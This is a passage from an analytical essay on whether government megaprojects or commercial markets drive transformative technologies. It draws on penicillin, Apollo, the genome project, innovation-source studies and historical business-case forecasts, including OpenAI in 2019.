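| Mapped sub-problems | Separate tasks that together would produce the end result | Bomb: separating uranium, working the metal, shaping the explosives |
| A known production function | Evidence of how much more progress each extra input buys | Genome: each machine read a predictable number of letters |
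| Capital intensity | Progress depends on equipment more than on rare insight | Bomb: two production sites took over four-fifths of the money |
| Parallel routes | Several ways round each likely obstacle | Bomb: three ways to separate uranium, plus plutonium |
| Fast feedback | Tests that quickly show what works | Penicillin: a culture showed its yield in about ten days |
| Behaviour of insiders | People with private knowledge suddenly seek or spend far more | Fifth Generation: misleading |

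The last sign has misled people before. In 1982 the Japanese government, which had good access to its country's computer industry, committed itself to a ten-year plan. An outsider who asked what the Japanese knew would have concluded that thinking machines were close, as Darpa and others roughly did. Levin and Maas accept that governments may sprint too early, and their own argument about rivalry is a reason to think this more likely. Once a state believes it could reach AGI by spending enough, it has to assume its rivals could too, so it may start before the science is ready.

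They also reason that AGI will probably have a runway because comparable projects, such as the atomic bomb, Apollo and the Human Genome Project, were all completed through large engineering efforts. But they list only completed projects, mentioning DARPA's failure only in a footnote and omitting Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

"Roadmap to a Roadmap" (2020) argues that AGI research had most likely not yet reached the "runway", the point at which a large project could achieve the goal quickly. One reason it gives is that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of American output at their peak, and the paper estimates that an effort on that scale would cost about $80 billion a year. The Human Genome Project reached its goal on a two-hundredth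 of that amount, so budget size is a poor guide to whether a project is ready.

### What happened after the goal

A project can meet its goal without changing how most people live or work. The atomic bomb was ready in 1945, but nuclear power still needed customers. The US Navy was the first, because a reactor needs no air and a submarine powered by one could stay submerged for weeks. American utilities had cheap coal and were less interested. The government paid for most of the first large civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with a reactor derived from naval work. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, expecting to make the money back on later orders.

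Utilities ordered nuclear reactors, but building costs rose instead of falling, and American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. France went much further, because a state-owned utility built a whole fleet. Nuclear plants now supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity. State funding had produced a commercial product, but buyers found it too expensive.

The US government was Apollo's only customer. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has landed there since. In its budget request the next year, NASA wrote of the programme that "FY 1974 funding is not required." Companies did make money from communications satellites, and Apollo bought many early chips, but neither market depended on sending anyone to the Moon. The government is now trying again with the Artemis programme. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares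 to Apollo* projects that Artemis will have spent roughly $105 billion by a first landing in 2028, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo by its first landing, both in roughly 2025 dollars.

The genome project produced a finished genome that other people could build on. Reading one person's genome still cost around $10 million in 2006. New machines from companies such as 454 Life Sciences and Solexa, which Illumina bought in 2007, then read millions of short fragments at once, and by 2022 the cost had fallen to around $500. Short fragments are hard to assemble from scratch, but a computer can match them against the finished genome from the public project. Most of the fall in cost came from companies competing to sell machines. Many of their customers were laboratories funded by public grants, and from 2004 the US government also paid inventors to work toward sequencing a genome for $1,000.

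### Penicillin as a counterexample

Of the five cases, penicillin is the strongest evidence against the view that transformative technologies come from many commercial products. Fleming reported in 1929 that it killed bacteria but said little about treating patients. The evidence that it worked as a drug came from a university in 1940 and 1941, when no company was yet producing it on a large scale. Governments then set a single goal, and within about four years there was a drug for infections that had routinely killed people. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, later thought that ample effort could have produced it ten years earlier.

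The effects went well beyond the Army. In the First World War, about as many American servicemen died of disease as of injury. In the Second, disease deaths were 7 per cent of injury deaths, though vaccines and other measures contributed to the fall. Gross and Sampat found that the kinds of drug the wartime committee had worked on yielded significantly more new medicines in the 1950s and 1960s. By the late 1950s Americans were spending an estimated $700 million a year on antibiotics, more than half of all prescription sales, according to Time. These effects were arguably smaller than those of steam or electricity, since they changed medicine far more than work. But they came faster, and they came closer to transforming society than the Moon landing did.

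Companies had a larger part in the penicillin project than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. They paid for much of the research, and Pfizer's skill with moulds came from its citric acid business. Companies were also already selling sulfa drugs, a rival treatment for infection that chemists had derived from a dye in the 1930s. These drugs cut deaths from some kinds of pneumonia and meningitis by two-thirds. Several American firms had done some work on penicillin before Florey arrived in the United States.

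It is hard to say how long companies alone would have taken to mass-produce penicillin. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that Dutch researchers outside the Allied programme developed their own production methods and had the drug on the market in 1946. That suggests a small group could do it without a war board and 21 plants. But by then the Allies had shown that penicillin could save many people and that factories could make it, assurance that companies had lacked in the 1930s.

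Production figures give a rough idea of what the government and companies each contributed to penicillin. American output rose more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945, while the government directed production, and about 20-fold from 1945 to 1949, when companies sold mainly to civilians. From 1943 to 1949 the price fell by about a third for each doubling of annual output. That is steeper than the usual 20 per cent for an experience curve, although experience curves normally use cumulative output. During the war the government bought the early, expensive doses, which few private patients could have afforded.

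Unlike the bomb and the Moon rocket, penicillin then had civilian buyers, who wanted the same drug as the army and could get it from a pharmacy. Nobody held a patent on the drug itself, so many firms could make it. A US appeals court, in an opinion published by Justia, described the competition as fierce and the profits as marginal. Companies responded by looking for newer antibiotics that they could patent, including broad-spectrum drugs, which act on many more kinds of bacteria. Drug companies took these later steps for profit, after the state had paid for the one that nobody would take for that reason.

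## Statistical studies: where innovations came from and what public programmes caused

A single case such as penicillin can't show how innovations usually come about, so economists and government agencies have studied large numbers of them in two ways. Some listed innovations and counted who was behind each one. Others looked for accidents of history that gave public money to some places or companies but not others, and compared what happened to them. Counting can show that the state or a private inventor contributed to an innovation, but it takes a comparison to show whether it would have happened anyway.

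### Inventors, weapons and the contraceptive pill

*The Sources of Invention* (Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, 1969) gives short histories of about sixty inventions, from air conditioning to the zip fastener. In more than half the cases, someone working independently had done the pioneering work. According to a summary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, the book's clearest conclusion is that simple generalisations are impossible. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, a libertarian tract, still presents the survey as refuting the idea that government must lead in research, although the sample excludes atomic energy.

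Patent records from the time make the result less striking. Hintz reports in *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D* that individuals received more American patents than companies until the early 1930s, and nearly half of all patents through the 1950s. If individuals did about half the inventing, we would expect them to appear in about half of the histories.

How the survey classifies an invention also depends on which part of the work counts as the invention. The survey lists penicillin as the work of individuals, which is fair if the invention is Fleming's mould and Florey's first patients, but not if it is the cheap drug that pharmacies sold in 1945. The survey also has survivorship bias. *Invention* (Edgerton, 2008) finds the same bias in histories of invention generally.

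In 1965 the Pentagon set out to learn which of its research had ended up in weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists compared 20 recent pieces of military equipment, including missiles, naval mines and a transport plane, with the older equipment each had replaced. They looked for ideas that the older version lacked and traced each one back to the people who first tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and found 710 of these ideas, which they called events.

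The Defense Department had paid directly for more than 85 per cent of the events. From 1945 to 1963 it spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If weapons designers had drawn on this research in proportion to spending, nearly 40 per cent of the events would have come from work that others funded. In 61 per cent of the events, the researchers had been working towards a specific military requirement. The teams classed 9 per cent of the 710 events as science, and only 0.3 per cent, about two events, as science with no practical goal.

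University scientists were unhappy with this. An early version of the report called the contribution of recent undirected science very small, and the Pentagon rewrote the passage after the National Science Foundation and the White House science office expressed concern. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a 1967 news item in *Physics Today*, reports that federal officials were considering a similar study of basic research. The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds basic research, then commissioned its own study.

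*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. Its researchers traced about 340 events in their history. They classed about 70 per cent as "non-mission" research, done without a practical use in mind, 20 per cent as research with a practical mission, and 10 per cent as development.

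### How far back to trace

Hindsight ignored everything before 1945, so it went back about 20 years at most. TRACES went back much further. It found that 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission events. If TRACES had counted only the 20 years before each innovation, it would have lost most of the non-mission research. Assuming that all the development work was recent, the non-mission share of all events would have fallen from 70 per cent to about 48 per cent.

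That is still far above 0.3 per cent, so the time limit explains only part of the disagreement. Another reason is that the Hindsight teams counted only what had changed since the previous weapon, so physics that both the old and the new missile depended on didn't count. The teams also gave every event the same weight. The transistor, one of the few events they credited to science, counted for as much as a small improvement to a torpedo. The Hindsight report concedes that someone who didn't know wave mechanics was unlikely to have invented the transistor.

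Two of these studies describe the electron microscope differently, and both descriptions are accurate. Jewkes and his co-authors list it among the inventions of individuals because of who built it. TRACES uses it as an example of what undirected science makes possible, because its builders drew on what they had learned from physicists.

Neither the Pentagon nor the National Science Foundation counted research that led nowhere, and each ended up with a study that supported its own way of spending money. Awkwardly for the Pentagon, though, the Hindsight teams reported that in three of their cases, including the Lance missile, development began after officials had been wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41 per cent of the Lance events, and 60 per cent of those for the Minuteman II, happened after development had started. So even experienced buyers with a clear goal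 were poor judges of whether a project was ready to begin.

### Prizes and patents

Block and Keller (2008), in *Where Do Innovations Come From?*, used the R&D 100 Awards, which a trade magazine has given to 100 new products each year since 1963. They picked 12 years at random between 1971 and 2006, three from each decade, and looked up who had developed each of the 1,200 winners. Private companies working without public partners produced 83 of the 97 American winners in 1971 and 27 of the 88 in 2006. Block and Keller then checked whether those 27 companies had received federal money.

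| American award winners in 2006 | Number |
|---|---|
| Developed with a public laboratory, a university, another public or non-profit body, or a recent publicly supported spin-off | 61 |
| Developed by private companies with federal money | 16 |
| No federal money found | 11 |
| Total | 88 |

Mazzucato cited these figures as showing that 77 of the 88 innovations were "fully dependent" on federal research support. Block and Keller's evidence shows only that federal money was involved. It could have paid for the whole invention or a small part of it.

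Nintil's *Where do innovations really come from?* objects to how Block and Keller handled joint projects. They credited anything that a company and a federal laboratory developed together to the public side. Nintil counted joint projects separately and treated small firms with federal grants as private, since those firms had chosen their own projects and done the work. By that method, private organisations, including foreign ones, won 53 of the 2006 awards, public laboratories and universities won 27, and joint projects between the two won another 27. These figures add up to 107, but there were only 100 winners, so the recount is rough. Still, most of the trend since the 1970s is a rise in joint projects, so crediting all of them to one side exaggerates that side's role.

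The awards also favour clever devices that engineers admire. They leave out most weapons and most improvements to manufacturing methods. Block and Keller compare the awards to the tip of an iceberg, because a winning product may rest on 20 earlier inventions, which they did not try to trace.

Patents allow a much larger count, since each one lists earlier work. Fleming, Greene and colleagues (2019), in *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation*, used every American patent by an American inventor since 1926. They treated a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if its text acknowledged federal support, or if it cited a patent or paper that did. The share of patents relying on federal research rose from a few per cent before the Second World War to 30.0 per cent in 2011 and was 28.2 per cent in 2017. From 1976 to 2016, 34.6 per cent of patents from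 start-ups with venture capital relied on federal research, compared with 21.7 per cent for companies in general.

An invention whose patent cites federal research might have been made without that research. Fleming and colleagues say they have no estimate of what inventors would have done without the funding.

The share also depends heavily on whether citations are included. *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses a register of patents that the government itself funded, which make up only about 3 per cent of the total. The two samples differ in years and nationality, but most of the gap between 3 per cent and 28 per cent comes from including citations.

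Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the government funds 3 per cent of all inventions, and each invention cites ten earlier ones at random. The chance that neither an invention nor any of the ten it cites had government money is 0.97 to the power 11, or about 72 per cent, so about 28 per cent of inventions "rely" on the government. The 28 per cent is close to the real figure partly by luck, because inventors mostly cite work in their own field and also cite papers. Counting the inventions cited by those ten adds 100 more, and the share rises to 97 per cent.

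The same method would show that practically every invention relies on private money. Someone who traces back far enough can therefore credit nearly everything to the state or to private inventors. Such figures mean little unless they are reported with the number of steps traced and the same calculation for the other side.

### Jumps in long trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for sudden jumps in technology, regardless of how the work was funded. It follows 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and measures each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, one would expect 610 today. A new record of 800 would be 95 years early.

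Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead: an Egyptian pyramid, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

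Nine of the ten were particular things that someone set out to build or do, but this is weaker evidence for deliberate projects than it looks, because several changed very little. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Jumps were much more common in features such as size (4.6 per trend) than in all other measures (0.7). A sponsor who cares about one feature can push it far ahead by giving up others, as the German army did when it accepted poor accuracy and a small shell to gain range.

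Some of the jumps also came out of gradual progress. Aeroplanes had been improving in speed and range for 16 years before one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ships, so the record for the fastest crossing jumped suddenly.

Penicillin caused no sudden fall in American deaths from syphilis, because doctors already had an effective, though unpleasant, treatment. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but it was not clearly a cheaper explosive. On average, 14 per cent of the progress in a trend came from large, clear jumps. This figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. They also warn that many of their historical figures are unreliable.

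### Separating cause from coincidence

Governments tend to fund fields that already look promising, so economists look for *natural experiments*, in which something unrelated to a field's prospects decided who got the money.

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, whose medical committee worked on penicillin, signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the peak, the government was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) treated each technology in each county as a separate cluster and measured the share of its 1940s patenting that the agency had funded. They then compared heavily funded clusters with the rest from 1930 to 1970.

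This method attributes only the difference in growth to the contracts. Suppose electronics patents rose from 100 to 300 a year in a county with contracts, and from 100 to 200 in a similar county without them. The method would attribute 100 of the extra 200 patents to the contracts. It works only if counties with and without contracts would otherwise have grown alike, as they had before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters without contracts. They also had more new companies and more jobs in related industries.

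Most of this growth came from people the agency had never paid. Gross and Sampat concluded that wartime contractors, patents that built directly on the wartime inventions, and later government money could not account for it. Companies had moved in or started up near the wartime research. The main weakness of their analysis is that the agency had chosen the fields. Radar and electronics might have taken off after 1945 even without contracts, and similar growth before the war cannot rule this out. Patenting in the same technologies grew much faster in the United States than abroad, which suggests that the contracts mattered, but many of the other countries were recovering from the war.

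Kantor and Whalley studied the space race. NASA may have favoured counties that were already thriving, so the two researchers needed a reason for its spending that was unrelated to local prospects, and they used Soviet competition. According to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, they used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which counties specialised in space technology before the race began. Those places received a windfall when the Soviet Union pulled ahead, and Kantor and Whalley could then compare them with other places from 1947 to 1992.

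*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) found that NASA spending increased manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports gains of 35 to 50 per cent in employment and investment at companies with NASA contracts, but little sign of benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring areas. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents. That figure seems to depend a good deal on the calculation, since Gross and Sampat cite a 2022 version of the research for a large return on each dollar.

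The American government also once changed the course of innovation without funding it. In 1956 it settled its antitrust suit against AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, and the company had to license all its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared the 7,820 or so patents with similar patents belonging to other companies. Later inventors cited the freed patents about 17 per cent more than one would otherwise expect, and much of the increase came from small, young companies. The choice of patents could not have caused the difference, because the settlement covered all of them and not only those that looked promising.

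There was no such increase in telephone equipment. AT&T still controlled that market and bought from its own factory, so a rival that could use the patents for free had nobody to sell to. Access to an idea helped only where there were buyers, which fits the argument about profitable next steps. But the study covers one exceptional laboratory, and a citation is weak evidence that anything useful followed.

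### Who sets the goal?

The US Air Force has run a more direct test of whether public money does more when the state sets the goal. Like other large agencies, it must spend a small share of its research budget on small firms. It used to invite firms to meet a published specification, such as one for a particular kind of sensor. From 2018 it also ran open contests, in which firms proposed whatever they thought the Air Force could use. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches.

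The comparison is possible because judges rank the proposals and the money runs out at some point in the ranking. If there is money for eight firms, the eighth and ninth are probably about equally good, and the main difference between them is that one got an award. Any difference in how they do later, averaged over many contests, is probably due to the award.

Firms that narrowly won an open contest were more likely than narrow losers to attract venture capital afterwards and to sell their technology to the military. Winning a conventional contest had no measurable effect on either outcome, but it did make a firm more likely to win further awards of the same kind. The open contests attracted younger firms with less experience of military work, so part of the benefit may come from who applied. The awards were also small and the firms had only a few years to show results, so this is poor evidence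 about projects like the Manhattan Project.

In the conventional contests, the Air Force chose the projects, which complicates Nintil's defence of small-firm grants as support for projects that companies choose themselves.

Most of the events in Hindsight came from research with a stated military purpose, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But the teams were studying weapons, so they could be expected to find mostly research that the Pentagon had ordered. They could not measure what the same money did for anyone else. The science that was useful in the most weapons, including information theory, inertial guidance and the transistor, came mostly from work not tied to a particular weapon. The people guiding that work knew the designers' problems in detail. In several important cases, researchers had fallen out with colleagues over the right approach and had to find new funding.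 The project's director concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding.

The newest study of the whole economy is closer to the Air Force result. Gazzani and colleagues used quarterly data on patents and productivity from 1950 to 2015 to test whether unusual growth followed bursts of patenting that economic conditions did not predict. Patents that the government funded but private organisations owned were 2 per cent of the total, yet they accounted for about 20 per cent of the medium-term variation in productivity (not 20 per cent of its growth). The link was strongest for the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which mostly fund projects that scientists propose, and weaker for the Defense Department. Patents that the government both funded and owned showed no clear effect on average, although the most original of them did.

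These are correlations, and 2 per cent of patents is a small share to account for such a large effect. Something else, such as a run of scientific discoveries, could have raised both public patents and growth. The defence figures probably miss secret work.

The government set the problem in both the wartime contracts and the space programme, but the effects of the wartime contracts spread much further. During the war it paid for research across many fields with civilian uses, and in 1945 the people and the knowledge became available to anyone who could think of a use for them. NASA went on buying things for the Moon landing that few other customers wanted. That may explain why its effects spread less, but the two programmes also differed in many other ways.

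On balance, public money seems to do more for the rest of the economy when people outside the sponsoring agency can choose how to use the results. Who posed the original problem seems to matter less, although a government that wants a particular thing, such as a bomb, still has to ask for it. The evidence for this comparison is thin because only the Air Force study varied the choice of goal while keeping the same sponsor.

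Whichever method they use, the researchers find that public money helped fund many more innovations than any official planned. Block and Keller, who favour a large role for government, describe American agencies that compete with one another to support new technologies, without a central plan. Most of this activity belongs in the same cell of the grid as Berkeley Unix, where the state pays and the people doing the work aim at the next product.

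### What patents and places leave out

Patents are a poor record of some of the largest changes, so these results don't measure transformation. Nobody had to buy a licence to use the Internet's communication protocols, and nobody held a patent on penicillin itself. Patent counts would understate the importance of both.

Comparing places has a different problem, which is that it detects less of a technology's value the more widely the technology spreads. If Apollo's orders made chips cheaper, every county in America could buy them at the lower price, including the counties that Kantor and Whalley used for comparison, so their method would show no effect from this.

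Averages also hide rare successes. Suppose one research contract in a thousand leads to something on the scale of the Internet. A study of 300 contracts has about a three-in-four chance of containing none, in which case it would report a modest return. If it contained one, it would report an enormous return that the next 300 contracts would be unlikely to repeat.

The studies also cover short periods compared with the changes they might be used to judge. Gross and Sampat follow their clusters for 25 years after the war, and Kantor and Whalley cover 45 years in all. A study of the 45 years after Watt patented his engine would have ended decades before steam had its main effect on productivity.

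Researchers also cannot get round this by sampling transformations directly, because there are too few of them. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists 24 transforming general-purpose technologies, going back to the domestication of plants.

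## Recorded forecasts: does a missing business case count against a transformation?

Bruce Sterling complained that the Singularity has no business model, and a sceptic can say the same of almost any predicted transformation. Written out, the argument runs:

1. People build expensive things only if somebody expects to profit from them.
2. Nobody can say who would profit from this one.
3. So people will probably not build it.

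Social Science Space's *To better forecast AI we need to learn where its money is* (2024) comes close to this view. It argues that leading scientists and technologists are usually wrong about how technology will develop, and recommends following the money.

The premise about profit is too strong, because the US government funded the atomic bomb and the Moon landings for other reasons. The premise that a customer or sponsor has to pay for every stage is easier to defend, and the Moon landings did end when their funding ended. On that premise, the sceptic should ask who will pay for the next stage, rather than who will profit from the finished transformation.

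The claim that nobody can say who would profit is about what people know, so one way to test it is to check what people said about earlier technologies before they knew the outcome. Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) collects many such judgements and argues that people regularly fail to foresee the uses even of inventions that already work. Rosenberg calls the evidence anecdotal and says the examples come from the century's most important innovations. People have also embellished some of the anecdotes in retelling them.

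### Five inventions that supposedly had no business case

Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, recalled in 1968 that the patent department at Bell Labs had at first refused to patent it because light had never been important to communications. Townes was an interested party recalling events from about ten years earlier, and Bell did obtain a patent in 1960. But the lawyers' reasoning was sensible. Light was no use for telephone calls without optical fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was too poor to carry them. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000. Anyone making a business case for the laser in communications around 1960 would have had to foresee much better fibre. In the meantime, laboratories and the armed forces bought lasers as instruments.

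The internal memo in which Western Union, the telegraph company, supposedly called the idea of the telephone "idiotic on the face of it" is a fake. It usually appears in the story that the company turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patent for $100,000. Wondermark's *True Stuff* found no trace of the memo in print before 1968, and Chauncey Depew, who supposedly received it as the company's president, was a railway lawyer who never held that post.

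The offer itself may be genuine. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2002) reports that the letters of Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's main backer, describe talks with Western Union from October 1876 to December 1877, but Western Union's letterbooks do not mention any before February 1878. Bell's assistant Thomas Watson first told the story in public in 1913.

But Western Union did see commercial value in the telephone. It bought rival patents, hired Edison to design a better instrument and entered the business. In the summer of 1879 its president was still insisting on at least half of a joint company with Bell. Hubbard wrote in 1878 that he doubted whether anyone could make a valuable instrument under the patent of 1876. So both sides thought telephones were worth selling and were fighting over who owned them. Rosenberg is more convincing when he observes that people first thought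 of the telephone as a business tool for short, specific messages, like the telegraph. That business case was sound for the first customers, but it left out nearly everyone who later had a telephone.

**The photocopier.** This is the best documented of the five because the sceptics gave their reasons in a report. In 1959 the consultancy Arthur D. Little assessed a new copier, the Model 914, for IBM. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) quotes the consultancy's conclusion that the machine "has no future in the office-copying-equipment market". The consultants thought the copier's greatest weakness might be that it had no specific purpose. IBM, Kodak and General Electric all turned it down.

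Their arithmetic was reasonable. A typical office copier sold for $300, and nine machines in ten made fewer than 100 copies a day. The 914 cost about $2,000 to manufacture. But its maker, Haloid, later renamed Xerox, leased it to customers for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each additional copy.

If an office had made 20 copies a day, or about 400 a month, Haloid would have collected only the $95 and needed 21 months to recover the manufacturing cost, before paying for any repairs. Customers actually averaged 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days that is 40,000 copies, of which 38,000 cost extra, so the monthly bill was about $1,615 and Haloid recovered the manufacturing cost in less than six weeks. Its revenue grew 41 per cent a year for a dozen years.

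Even Haloid's president, Joe Wilson, had not expected so much copying, but he did have a business case when three large companies and a respected consultancy could not find one. Sceptics who say that nobody can identify a business case often know only that the people they asked could not.

**The mobile phone.** J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, said in 1915 that wireless telephones would mainly reach places where wires could not go. Around 1980 AT&T forecast 900,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, according to Time's *Shocker*, which also reproduces a 1980 Motorola forecast of 207,399 phones in ten large markets.

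The forecast that people cite as AT&T's failure to see a market also led Craig McCaw, who ran a modest cable-television company, to enter that market. According to WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, McCaw found AT&T's figures in 1981 in papers filed with the Federal Communications Commission. He began applying for mobile licences, which then cost about $4.50 for each resident of the area they covered, and used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend money against the licences.

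The forecast implied about one subscriber for every 300 Americans, so a licence cost about $1,350 per expected subscriber. At $100 a month per subscriber, revenue would match the licence price in just over a year, though the network would cost more. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 120, but it was still a good enough reason to buy. In 1989 McCaw paid $350 per resident.

People recognized the larger market for cell phones gradually. In 1984 phones cost $2,500, and Fortune's *When cell phones were a hot new industry* (2020) looks back on an article by a journalist who had doubts about prices. According to RCR Wireless, a telephone company's marketing director seemed boastful that year for forecasting more than two million subscribers by 2000. By 1991 an AT&T survey suggested that more than half of American households would be interested in some kind of personal phone service if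 it had been widely available for ten years.

**Web search.** Google raised $25 million in June 1999. *Can Google's search engine find profits?* (Zaret, 1999) reported that co-founder Larry Page would say only what the company would not do to make money. BusinessWeek's *Will Google's Purity Pay Off?* (2000) and *Google's Toughest Search Is for a Business Model* (Hansell, 2002) also questioned whether Google could make money. Techdirt's *A Look Back At The Worries That Google Would Never Make Money* adds a 2001 article in *Wired* and acknowledges that Techdirt's writer had not expected Google to survive. Shortly before Google went public in 2004, Knowledge at Wharton quoted a sceptic who doubted that paid listings or advertising would be enough, although Google had made a profit of more than $100 million the year before.

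Page gave a different account in a 2002 talk. He said Google's sources of revenue, targeted advertising and providing search to other companies, were remarkably close to the plan investors had first seen (Stanford eCorner, *How Does Google Actually Make Money?*). A founder has reason to remember it that way. Still, another company, Overture, was already making money from advertisements tied to searches, so by 2002 outsiders had a working example.

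The story that Excite, a rival search site, refused to buy Google is also weak evidence of a missing business case. *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999* (Weintraub, 2010) reports that Excite's chief executive, George Bell, was not interested. Bell told the Internet History Podcast that Larry Page's terms had been too hard. Excite already ran the second most popular search site, so it knew that search could be a business. Google's founders also had a product to sell. According to Time's *In Search of the Real Google*, they tried to license their technology to other search engines, but nobody met their price.

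### Why the whole is harder to see than the next step

Of the five technologies checked, only the laser seems to have had no business case, and only for its use in telephone networks. For each of the other four, somebody expected to sell the immediate product at a profit, but none of these people left a reasoned estimate of how large the whole technology would become.

Guglielmo Marconi's plans for radio show the same split. He expected to sell private messages between two points to steamship companies, newspapers and navies. This was a good business case for the next step, because wires could not reach a ship. But he did not think of radio as a way to address a mass audience. When someone first proposed broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of no regular use for it except Sunday sermons.

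Rosenberg argues that people miss an invention's larger use partly because new inventions start out primitive, so a forecast can be right about the existing machine and wrong about its descendants. Rosenberg reports that IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., rejected the idea of a large market for computers in the late 1940s. That opinion was sensible for a machine that had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a large room. The line usually credited to Watson, that the world needed about five computers, has no known source. Experts can be wrong about the engineering too. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

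People also picture a new technology as a supplement to the old one, as when they expected railways to feed canals. Many large uses are in industries the inventor knows nothing about. In 1956, when offices were already buying computers to do their accounts, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said it would be an amazing coincidence if the logic of a machine for solving differential equations also suited a machine for department-store bills.

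Rosenberg concludes that the people deciding faced something closer to ignorance than to uncertainty, because they had no useful probabilities to work with. If that is right, a missing business case tells us little, since most of the eventual winners would have lacked one too. But developers sometimes foresee the same market and disagree about whether they can bring the cost down enough to reach it. American developers of the video recorder first thought of it as equipment for television stations, though some of them, like their Japanese competitors, could see the much larger market in homes. Rosenberg thinks the Japanese companies went ahead because their manufacturing experience convinced them that they could bring the cost down.

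### OpenAI in 2019

In spring 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, who ran the AI company OpenAI, how it planned to make money. Altman replied that it had never made any revenue and had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue". He said the company had made investors a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman said they could laugh but this was really the plan.

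This is better evidence than most of the anecdotes about the telephone or Google, because somebody recorded it at the time and Altman was the person most likely to know of a business case if there was one. The company had been even vaguer in its early days. Altman later described it, in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, as a research lab with strong conviction and no real plan of action. He said its staff were trying to make software play video games and found it hard to imagine a product.

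Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, recounts the 2019 exchange for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. He writes that investors put money in anyway because interest rates had been low for years and they had got used to backing companies that promised enormous scale and lost money. He also suspects that the founders had other business aims, such as holding back Google. Either would be a reason to invest without a revenue forecast. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion.

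OpenAI began charging software developers for access to a language model in 2020, although Merchant writes that it had no business model before DALL-E, its image generator, and ChatGPT. This was about a year after Altman said there was no plan, and it did not involve a generally intelligent system working out what to sell. According to Search Engine Journal, a later interviewer worried instead about how $20 billion of revenue could support $1.4 trillion of spending commitments.

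### Technologies that stalled

The technologies discussed so far all eventually found customers. Sceptics can point to some that did not, such as the supersonic airliner, AT&T's Picturephone and molecular manufacturing (building things with the molecule-scale assemblers Drexler described).

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde. Rosenberg calls it a spectacular success in flight and a financial disaster, which cost the two countries' taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Airlines showed interest during the 1960s by taking out options on more than 70 of the aircraft, though these did not oblige them to buy. Only the British and French national airlines bought any, and 14 entered service.

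In 1970 AT&T began offering businesses in Pittsburgh the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, for $160 a month. It expected a million sets to be in use by 1980, but there were never more than a few hundred.

AT&T forecast a million Picturephones by 1980 and, about a decade later, 900,000 mobile phones by 2000. The first forecast was too high by a factor of a thousand or more, and the second was too low by a factor of about 120. Anyone choosing between the two products based on AT&T's business cases would have had no reason to prefer the mobile phone.

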